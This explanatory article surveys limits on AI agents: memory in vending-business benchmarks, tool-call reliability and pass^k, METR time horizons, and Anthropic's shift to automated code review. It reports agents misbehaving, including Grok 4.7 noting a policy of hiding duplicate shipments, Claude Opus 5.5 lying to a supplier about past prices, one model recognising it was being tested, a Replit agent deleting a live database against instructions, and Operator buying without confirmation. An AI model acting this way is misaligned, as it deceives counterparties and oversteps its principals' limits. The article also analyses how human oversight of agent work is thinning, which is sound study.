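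What the zero describes matters more for deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues regard large context windows and retrieval as workarounds that hide the weakness, and Reynolds says they "fake persistence". A company that wants an agent to leave its server alone on the 31st has little reason to care whether the persistence is fake. But Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that relying on huge windows will fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Tests in which agents run a shop come close to checking this prediction.

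### The vending machine

METR, which evaluates AI models, had measured agents on long and difficult tasks. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) was designed so that each step is easy and only the length makes the task hard. Their company, Andon Labs, simulated a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, emails wholesalers, sets prices and has the machine restocked. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

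Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but at each step the model saw only the latest 30,000. For anything older, it had a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable store that used embeddings. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and reported these averages, apart from the worst run:

| Model | Net worth at end | Worst run | Day the window filled | Day sales stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
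| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 52 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 57 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 111 | 25 |

One person who had never seen the task worked on it for five hours and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged much more than that, but sold nothing in its worst run.

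Many of the collapses began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, although they might come later that day. When restocking failed, the agent turned to irrelevant actions instead of waiting. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it had closed the business, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action and shortened its deadlines from thirty days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out its tool calls as ordinary text and got nothing done for about 1,300 messages.

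Backlund and Petersson concluded that the agents' breakdowns in Vending-Bench did not stem from memory limits. Across the nine models, the day the context window filled was only weakly correlated with the day sales stopped (0.167). When they tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, the agents with the larger window did worse.

The correlation is less convincing than the window experiment. It rests on nine averages, and it mainly tests whether ever longer inputs confuse the model. Forgetting would hurt an agent after the window fills and old text starts to drop out, and seven of the nine models did stop making sales after that point. But an agent that failed only through forgetting should do better with a bigger window, and GPT-4o mini did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote a long summary of nearly every day's business on its scratchpad and never read any of them again.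 In Hughes's terms, "the window is too small" was probably the wrong critical problem in these runs, because the agents had somewhere to keep information and were bad at using it.

### A real shop, and better tests

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent's tools included a notes tool, web search and a way to talk to customers on Slack. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the agent lost money, had an identity crisis and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value.

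For a second phase, Anthropic gave the agent customer-records software, among other changes, and opened shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Storing facts outside the model may have helped, but it is impossible to say how much, because Anthropic also used more powerful models. According to The Decoder, customers could still manipulate the agent, which better records would not obviously prevent.

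The later version of the simulated test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a full simulated year, with suppliers who overcharge or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. It also provides better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, in which the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the test, gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens, with older text cut automatically. If that is right, the context window holds about a thousandth of what the model writes.

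Even so, Andon Labs reports that the top models use tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. In the 2025 test, every leading model slowed markedly after about 120 days. Final balances have also risen quickly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists final balances of $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for its successor, Grok 4.7. By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about the leaderboard.

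Money is a poor measure of memory, however, because an agent can also earn more by haggling better. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, and 新智元 lists weak memory as only one of several reasons. The model placed small orders that missed wholesale discounts, and it paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also suspected it was being tested, and recalled from the original paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price.

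### Whether memory still holds agents back

Developers have enlarged context windows and made models better at using them. ClawBeat's *Google’s Gemini 4 Carbon tops the charts (for now)* (2026) says that one of Carbon's biggest leads over rival models, 24 points, was in reasoning over long inputs. Coding agents now commonly keep project notes in files and summarise their own history when the window fills up.

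Developers also have agents hand work to a fresh agent, which starts with a short brief and an almost empty context window. This keeps irrelevant text out, but the two agents share only the brief and whatever the new agent reports back. In the first Vending-Bench, a separate sub-agent did the physical jobs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often questioned it afterwards about what it had done, while the other models generally gave their instructions and did not check.

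Continual learning, in which the weights keep changing during use, would be a more radical fix. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might be a LoRA-style module that continually adjusts the model. The gains on Vending-Bench 2 suggest that agents can improve a lot without it, at least when they can write down what they need to know, such as stock levels, prices and suppliers' addresses. For that sort of work, memory is no longer a reason not to deploy an agent, though it adds to the cost of running one. Memory probably still matters more in jobs that people learn by practice, where experienced workers could not easily write down what they know.

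Newer business tests have exposed weaknesses other than memory. *AutoVend* (2026) has one agent manage twenty vending machines from a shared warehouse and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five models tested did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules. The models seem to have more trouble coordinating stock and visits than remembering them.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents started fifteen real businesses, and all of them lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help. The five run by GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing. The fifteen businesses made only twelve sales in total, so they lacked customers. Also, 77 hours is too short to show much about memory over months.

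### Notes that outlive the test

The notes that let an agent work for a year can also preserve its mistakes for that long. Suppose the billing agent guesses that a customer is exempt from tax and writes this down as a fact. A month later it reads the note without the reasoning behind it, leaves the tax off an invoice, and records that it followed company practice. Each reuse makes the guess look better supported. Outsiders may also plant instructions in an agent's memory.

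Andon Labs observed something similar in September 2026, though it involved misconduct rather than an honest mistake. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. A policy like this can affect every decision the agent makes after reading it, whereas a bad decision in an email affects one supplier.

The same tests show that bad memory can be hard to tell from dishonesty. Andon Labs found that models misremember prices "all the time", so it counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. A supplier who saw only the email could not have known whether the model was lying or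 misremembering. Anyone supervising such an agent needs a record of what was in its context window at the time, as well as of what it did.

These observations show that agents write harmful notes, but without a controlled experiment they don't show how much harm the notes cause. A tester could measure that by giving the same jobs to copies of one agent that start with an empty notes file, several months of the agent's own notes, or notes containing a planted error. The differences in the copies' mistakes, and the time they take to correct the planted error, would show how far errors in the notes carry into later work.

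Such results would matter for release testing. Testing an agent with an empty notes file shows how it behaves when first deployed, but the results become less reliable as its notes accumulate. A developer who never tests the agent with a long history deploys it without completing the safety test, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

Continual learning would make this worse. If a developer updated an agent's weights every night for each of 1,000 customers, it would produce 365,000 versions a year, too many to put through a full set of safety tests. The developer would probably replace the full tests with a short automatic check after each update. LoRA offers some protection, because the developer can remove the correction and restore the model it originally tested. But doing so would also erase everything the agent has learned for that customer, so the developer would have a commercial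 reason to hesitate.

A model that learned through its weights would no longer score the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues recorded, but it would make the agent harder to inspect. Andon Labs could find Grok's policy on duplicate shipments because the agent had written it down. If Grok had picked up the same habit through its weights, the testers could have found it only by catching the agent hiding a shipment. Hughes's iron ships are a fair comparison, because there too an improvement to one part made another less reliable.

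## Tool use: agents that succeed once but not every time

An agent can remember its instructions perfectly and still fail to carry them out. In 2024, leading agents solved fewer than half the tasks in a well-known test of simulated customer service, and they often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. Agents have since become much more likely to complete a given task, but how much more consistent they have become is less clear, partly because many published scores come from a single attempt at each task.

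### How a tool call goes wrong

The software around a model gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the arguments it needs. To use a tool, the model replies with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The software runs the call and adds the result to the context window, where the model reads it before choosing the next step.

Suppose the billing agent has to refund a customer $40. It may pick the wrong tool and cancel the invoice instead. It may pick the right tool but enter $400, or choose another customer with the same name. The payment company may have changed its interface to expect amounts in cents, in which case the customer gets 40 cents. All of these calls run without an error, so nothing prompts the agent to check them.

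In other cases the tool does report a problem. The agent's account may lack permission to issue refunds, or the payment service may take too long to respond. The agent can miss the error message in a page of output and tell the customer that the money is on its way. It can also notice the error and handle it badly, such as by looking for a way around the missing permission or by repeating a slow request. If the first request did go through, the customer is refunded twice.

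Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google later adopted. Without a shared standard, connecting ten agent products to a hundred services could take 1,000 separate connections, one for each pairing. If each product and service supports the standard instead, developers need to build only 110 implementations.

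Under the protocol, a service runs a program called a server. The agent's software gets a list of tools from the server, sends calls in a fixed format and receives the results. The server can report that its tools have changed and can mark a result as an error, which makes both problems easier to notice. But the protocol can't check whether $400 was the right amount. It has also made it easy to give an agent hundreds of tools. Their descriptions take up room in the context window, and having more tools gives the agent more chances to choose the wrong one.

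### A hundred steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and each error is independent of the others and ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To finish 90% of such tasks, it could make only about one error in 950 steps.

Real agents often do better than this because they can recover from errors. If an agent still makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Learning to catch and repair errors can therefore help as much as making 90% fewer of them.

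The assumption of independence also fails when agents can recover from errors, because whether an error matters then depends on what the agent does afterwards. An error the agent misses can make later ones more likely, as happened when the vending agents assumed their goods had arrived and tried to stock them. Errors can also repeat across attempts. An agent that has misunderstood the company's refund rule will probably get the same refund wrong every time, while handling address changes correctly. This agent can have the same average success rate as one that fails at random.

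### Succeeding on every attempt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all *k* separate attempts, averaged over tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, so it rises with more attempts while pass^k falls. Two agents can both average 50% and differ widely on pass^8, which is 50% for an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, but 0.4% for one that solves every task half the time.

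To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power instead gives 0.32, and that method overestimates on average when there are few attempts.

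In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help that customer using a company's tools and following the company's written policy. The grader compares the company's database at the end with the correct result, so an agent that issues the wrong refund fails even if it was polite. Yao and colleagues found that even leading agents such as GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks. In the retail tasks, their chance of solving the same task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%.

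The successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 technical-support tasks for a telephone company. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer in these tasks can also use tools, so the agent has to coordinate with a customer who is also making changes. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and an average of 78.6% across 30 models. On the newer τ³-bench, the best of four models had reached 72.9% by June 2026, according to LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench*.

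If these scores are single-attempt success rates, they still limit what pass^k can be. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every task is equally hard, so an average of 99.3% means that pass^8 is at least 0.993⁸, or about 94%. Inconsistency has therefore largely stopped being a problem on that set of tasks. With an average of 72.9%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 8% to 72.9%, so a company can learn little from the average about whether it could rely on the agent.

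The tests have also had faults. A later audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and some of these errors caused correct work to be marked wrong. Princeton removed one set of results from its leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test. It has since stopped adding new models so that it can focus on measuring reliability.

### Reliability and accuracy

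That work produced the broadest study of the subject. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures for them:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar actions and cost about the same.
- *Robustness* is whether an agent does as well when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
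- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded.
- *Safety*, in a narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after the audit. Each agent did every task five times. They also reworded the requests, changed the tools' formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

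Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or its format changed, though the tests covered only some of the changes agents meet in practice. Oddly, many coped less well with a reworded request, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

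The finding about reliability is easy to overstate, because of how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its attempts, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails gets a score of 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If the failing agent improves to three successes in five attempts, its score falls from 1 to 0.04, although most customers would prefer the improved agent. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate reliability from capability, which helps show what developers have neglected. But the number of tasks an agent completes every time can rise a lot while its reliability score stays nearly flat, and a buyer needs pass^k to see that rise.

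The newest models clearly improved on some of the separate measures. They broke far fewer rules, and their confidence matched their accuracy better on average. They also generally got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. This ability matters for oversight because if an agent could reliably identify its doubtful cases, a company could have people check only those. An agent's confidence matches its accuracy on average if it is 90% confident about everything and right 90% of the time, but that confidence doesn't help a checker find the 10% it got wrong.

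### How long a task an agent can finish

METR compares agents with people by a different method. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defined the 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take over tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It then has each agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve, which has the form

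success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Neither figure is the time an agent spends working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

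| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 50% horizon is five to ten times the 80% horizon, which is more than compounding errors would produce. An agent that made fatal errors at a steady rate and succeeded half the time on twelve-hour tasks would succeed about 93% of the time on 70-minute tasks, but the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives 80%. Some short tasks must be hard for reasons that have little to do with their length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives direct evidence of this from an earlier model, GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had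 mixed results across attempts on the rest.

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised may need it to succeed 99% of the time. Extending the Opus 4.6 curve to that success rate gives a time horizon of about 19 seconds, but this mostly shows that extending the curve so far is unreliable. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

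By spring 2026, METR's tasks had become too short for the best models. METR can only estimate a model's horizon with a mix of tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis had also begun to affect the estimates. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

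Outside analysts have found the trend in METR's time horizons more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

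METR published new results in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and agents did worse on these. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

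### Company research and paid projects

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading. Requests inside a company are more likely to leave out details. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers use agents. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results also varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models).

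In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a person had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who wants the work done can reasonably count these as successes, but they are weak evidence that the agent could have worked alone.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. One projection put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which Naam calculates was 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure inside Google. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is a good warning against extrapolation, but it exaggerates the difference between tests and real work, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. The 80% horizon that METR measured for Opus 4.6,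 an older model, was 70 minutes, about six times OpenAI's figure. Employees may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, as Naam discusses.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. It tests agents on real freelance projects and measures the share of results at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%.

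An increase that large in thirteen months is good evidence that agents aren't stuck. But a client who hired the best agent would still get unsatisfactory work more than half the time. The index doesn't measure how much of the shortfall comes from tools, since a project can fail because of a corrupted file, a misread request or an ugly design. Anthropic's other results suggest that operating the software is often the easier part. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a test of using a computer through its screen but 51.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. The tests differ in difficulty, so the 38-point gap is only rough evidence of this.

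### Where tool reliability still limits agents

Tool reliability no longer holds agents back much where software can check the result and a mistake is easy to undo. An agent that writes code can run the tests, read the error and try again, so an unreliable step takes extra time and computing rather than ruining the whole task. But on the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, even unlimited attempts would have raised GPT-5's success rate only from roughly half to about two thirds, because it failed the remaining third every time.

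Reliability matters much more for refunds, payments, bookings and deletions, where the first attempt takes effect. Even with a 99.3% success rate, a company that handles 10,000 requests a day would have 70 failures daily, and its losses would depend on what those failures were. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, and that serious violations were rare. Capping the size of refunds or keeping a recoverable copy of anything the agent deletes is often easier than raising its success rate from 99.3% to 99.99%.

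Better tool use would help less with open-ended research. METR's staff found that an agent can make every tool call correctly and still design an evaluation nobody wants.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real operation. Deployment would then have to wait until the agent was reliable enough. They also describe damage done by two agents already in use. An assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Coding assistants still spread widely, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to people reviewing the code before it takes effect. The reviewers make up for the agent's unreliability, but this takes more of their time as the agent writes more code.

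## Code review when agents write most of the code

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Claude models began to write code faster than the company's engineers could read it. By September, Anthropic was merging several times as many changes a day as in May, and software was doing much of the review. The company has published enough about this for readers to ask whether automated review replaced the human check or Anthropic in practice bypassed that check.

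A programmer or an agent proposes a change to a shared program, usually called a pull request. Automated tests run on it, and at most companies a colleague also reads it and may ask for corrections. Once the colleague approves, the author merges the change into the shared code, and it later reaches users. If it causes trouble, someone can revert it, which restores the old code. Review is mainly a form of verification, but reviewers also look for security holes and changes nobody asked for.

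### From reading code to storing it

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat high.

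Anthropic also reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck, and cited Amdahl's law. Some arithmetic shows how quickly this happens. Anthropic (2026) gave figures of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 in September. If each change takes ten minutes to read, and a reader does nothing else for eight hours a day, the company needs

2,500 × 10 minutes ≈ 417 hours, or 52 readers, in May

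30,000 × 10 minutes = 5,000 hours, or 625 readers, in September

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, so roughly one in six would have to read code all day. This estimate assumes that each change takes ten minutes to review, and a large change can take much longer.

The two figures exaggerate the growth, because the first is a monthly average and the second is close to a one-day record. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's chart, which peaks at 30,401 changes on 9 September. Earlier that month the company was merging about 17,000 changes a day. Reading that many would still take about 354 people, nearly seven times the number needed in May.

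By October Anthropic was saying that the bottleneck had moved to source control (the system that stores every version of the code), builds (which turn code into working programs) and automated testing. Tests alone required about 25 million copies of the code a day, and each compressed copy took up more than 25 gigabytes, so sending full copies would have meant moving over 600 million gigabytes a day. A team of seven built a replacement called Scion, with a lot of help from Claude, and the company moved its main repository to it in five months.

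Source control was a good critical problem in Hughes's sense because engineers could measure the load and nobody valued the old system's slowness. Review is harder to treat this way because human reviewers spend some of that time considering whether the change is a good idea. Anthropic also noted that every bottleneck it removes immediately leads to more code, so a faster system for storing code puts more pressure on the people or software reviewing it.

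### How much people still read

Automated review at Anthropic began well before human review became the bottleneck. In a July interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that people had at first reviewed every line of Claude Code, and that moving away from this had taken more than six months. The team would pick a set of files, check that the automated reviewer caught all the issues in them, and then stop requiring human review of changes to those files. In July, *code owners*, who are responsible for particular parts of the program, still read every change to the most critical parts. Claude did the whole review for a growing share of changes to the outer layers.

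The fullest account came in October. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with two colleagues, describes the path of a typical change:

1. Before anyone proposes the change, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the work with an empty context window.
2. Automated tests run on the proposed change. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving ones by severity. A separate review looks for security problems. Open findings from either review block the merge.
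3. A classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. After the merge, Anthropic's own employees use the new version first. It then goes out to customers gradually, and engineers can switch features off or revert the change.

According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a critical commentary on the process, the parts that always need a person's approval include billing and the program's automatic updater. An agent's approval never counts as a person's.

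The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human in the loop. That human can be the author, who may simply be the engineer who asked Claude for the change, and in that case no second person looks at it. Engineers traditionally wanted a second reader because authors tend to overlook their own mistakes, and an author who has only described the change to an agent may not even have read it closely.

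Wang reports good results. Between June and September, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that someone had to revert fell by more than 40%. Taking both figures at their minimum, the number of reverted changes went from 1 to

2 × 0.6 = 1.2

so reverts may have become rarer per change and slightly more frequent per week. Customers experience the total number of faults, although a rising total would be a reasonable price for twice as much useful software. Reverts are also an imperfect measure of bad code. An engineer who finds a bug can fix it with another change instead of reverting the first one, and a security hole that nobody has noticed doesn't lead to a revert at all. Wang's team watches the incident rate as well, which covers some of this.

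These rules and results apply to Claude Code, which has its own repository, while the 30,000 changes a day went into Anthropic's main repository. Wu said the automated reviewer runs on every repository in the company, but that doesn't show how often a person also reads the changes. Anthropic's engineers could read every change if each of them spent a large part of the day on it, but this seems unlikely because the company describes human attention as its scarcest resource.

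For Claude Code, at least, automated review has replaced human review of many low-risk changes, but the riskiest ones still wait for a code owner to read them. This is more careful than dropping review, and the falling share of changes that get reverted is some evidence that automated review works.

### What the automated reviewer catches

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. A review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users. This is impressive because Anthropic's own engineers had written the code and missed them. It shows that the automated reviewer is worth adding to existing checks, but not that it can replace a person.

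Suppose a team's changes contain 100 bugs, of which human reviewers catch 80 and the other 20 cause incidents. Adding an automated reviewer that catches a third of those 20 cuts the incidents to about 13. If the team then stops human review, the total depends on how many of the other 80 bugs the automated reviewer catches. If it catches 90% of them, 8 more get through and the total is about 21, roughly the same as with human review alone. If it catches only a third, the total is about 67. The retrospective test is consistent with both outcomes because it covered only bugs that human reviewers had missed. To find out which is closer to the truth, Anthropic would have to run the automated reviewer on changes where people had found bugs and count how many of those bugs it missed.

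The team's gradual method partly does this, because it exempts files only after comparing the automated reviewer's findings with known problems. Wu also said the team adds the changes behind each incident to a set of test cases. New versions of the reviewer must not do worse on that set, and new models have to pass it before they replace old ones. The method is sensible, but its test cases come from mistakes that someone eventually noticed, and a new model may make kinds of mistakes that no earlier model made.

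Paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so their errors may coincide. Say that each of five agents has a 20% chance of missing a particular bug. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. If they miss it because of a blind spot that they share, the chance is still one in five, however many agents look.

There is some evidence that such blind spots exist. When paddo replayed real changes from a working codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol repeatedly left out an instruction to users that Claude Sonnet never omitted in 80 runs. But on another change, models from every lab failed.

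Paddo also looked at five weeks of logs from projects where another company's model reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. Paddo admits that the numbers are rough. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, the Claude reviews ran at medium effort, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Still, a second model costs much less than a second person, and a company that has given up human review of some changes has a good reason to try one.

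Automated reviewers also create work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change to Claude Code went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that the reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. The team now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. On the Scion project, Anthropic found that having models criticise each other's work was very effective but sometimes short-sighted, and experienced engineers had to stop Claude from complicating the design to meet hypothetical concerns.

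Code review is meant to find bugs and, according to Wang, to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. An automated reviewer does little for the second purpose when nobody reads its comments. InfoQ reports that, according to the Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. That is probably true of most large programs, but in the past somebody usually understood each part. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A team in that state can still revert a bad change quickly, but will find it harder to judge whether the whole system is working as it should.

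### The work of managing agents

Engineers spend some of the time they save on reading looking after agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, calls this *meta-work*. It includes monitoring groups of agents, building tools to see what they are doing, writing their instructions and setting one agent to review another. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. These figures are shares of sessions, not working hours.

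By August, agents in these sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, yet about 80% of the elapsed time in a session was spent waiting for a person. If people kept responding at the same speed, even infinitely fast agents would make sessions only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. Eliminating the wait without changing the agents would make sessions five times as fast. A company that looks only at speed will therefore focus on reducing the time spent waiting for people.

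Many people already cannot read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports an estimate of how long an employee would need to read a week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, although a week has only 168. Much of this output is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to see, so the estimate is better evidence of volume than of missed checks. Still, somebody, or some program, has to choose what people look at.

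Agents are not good at helping with that choice. One engineer compared them to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex systems, connects this with an older finding from automation research that a machine makes a poor teammate if it can't tell what the person is busy with. By this account, the critical problem might be better stated as "agents can't tell which of their questions are urgent" than as "people respond too slowly".

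Hochstein also points out that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee. The 80% figure shows that people are the bottleneck in these sessions, but they are a reverse salient only if the company needs the extra output.

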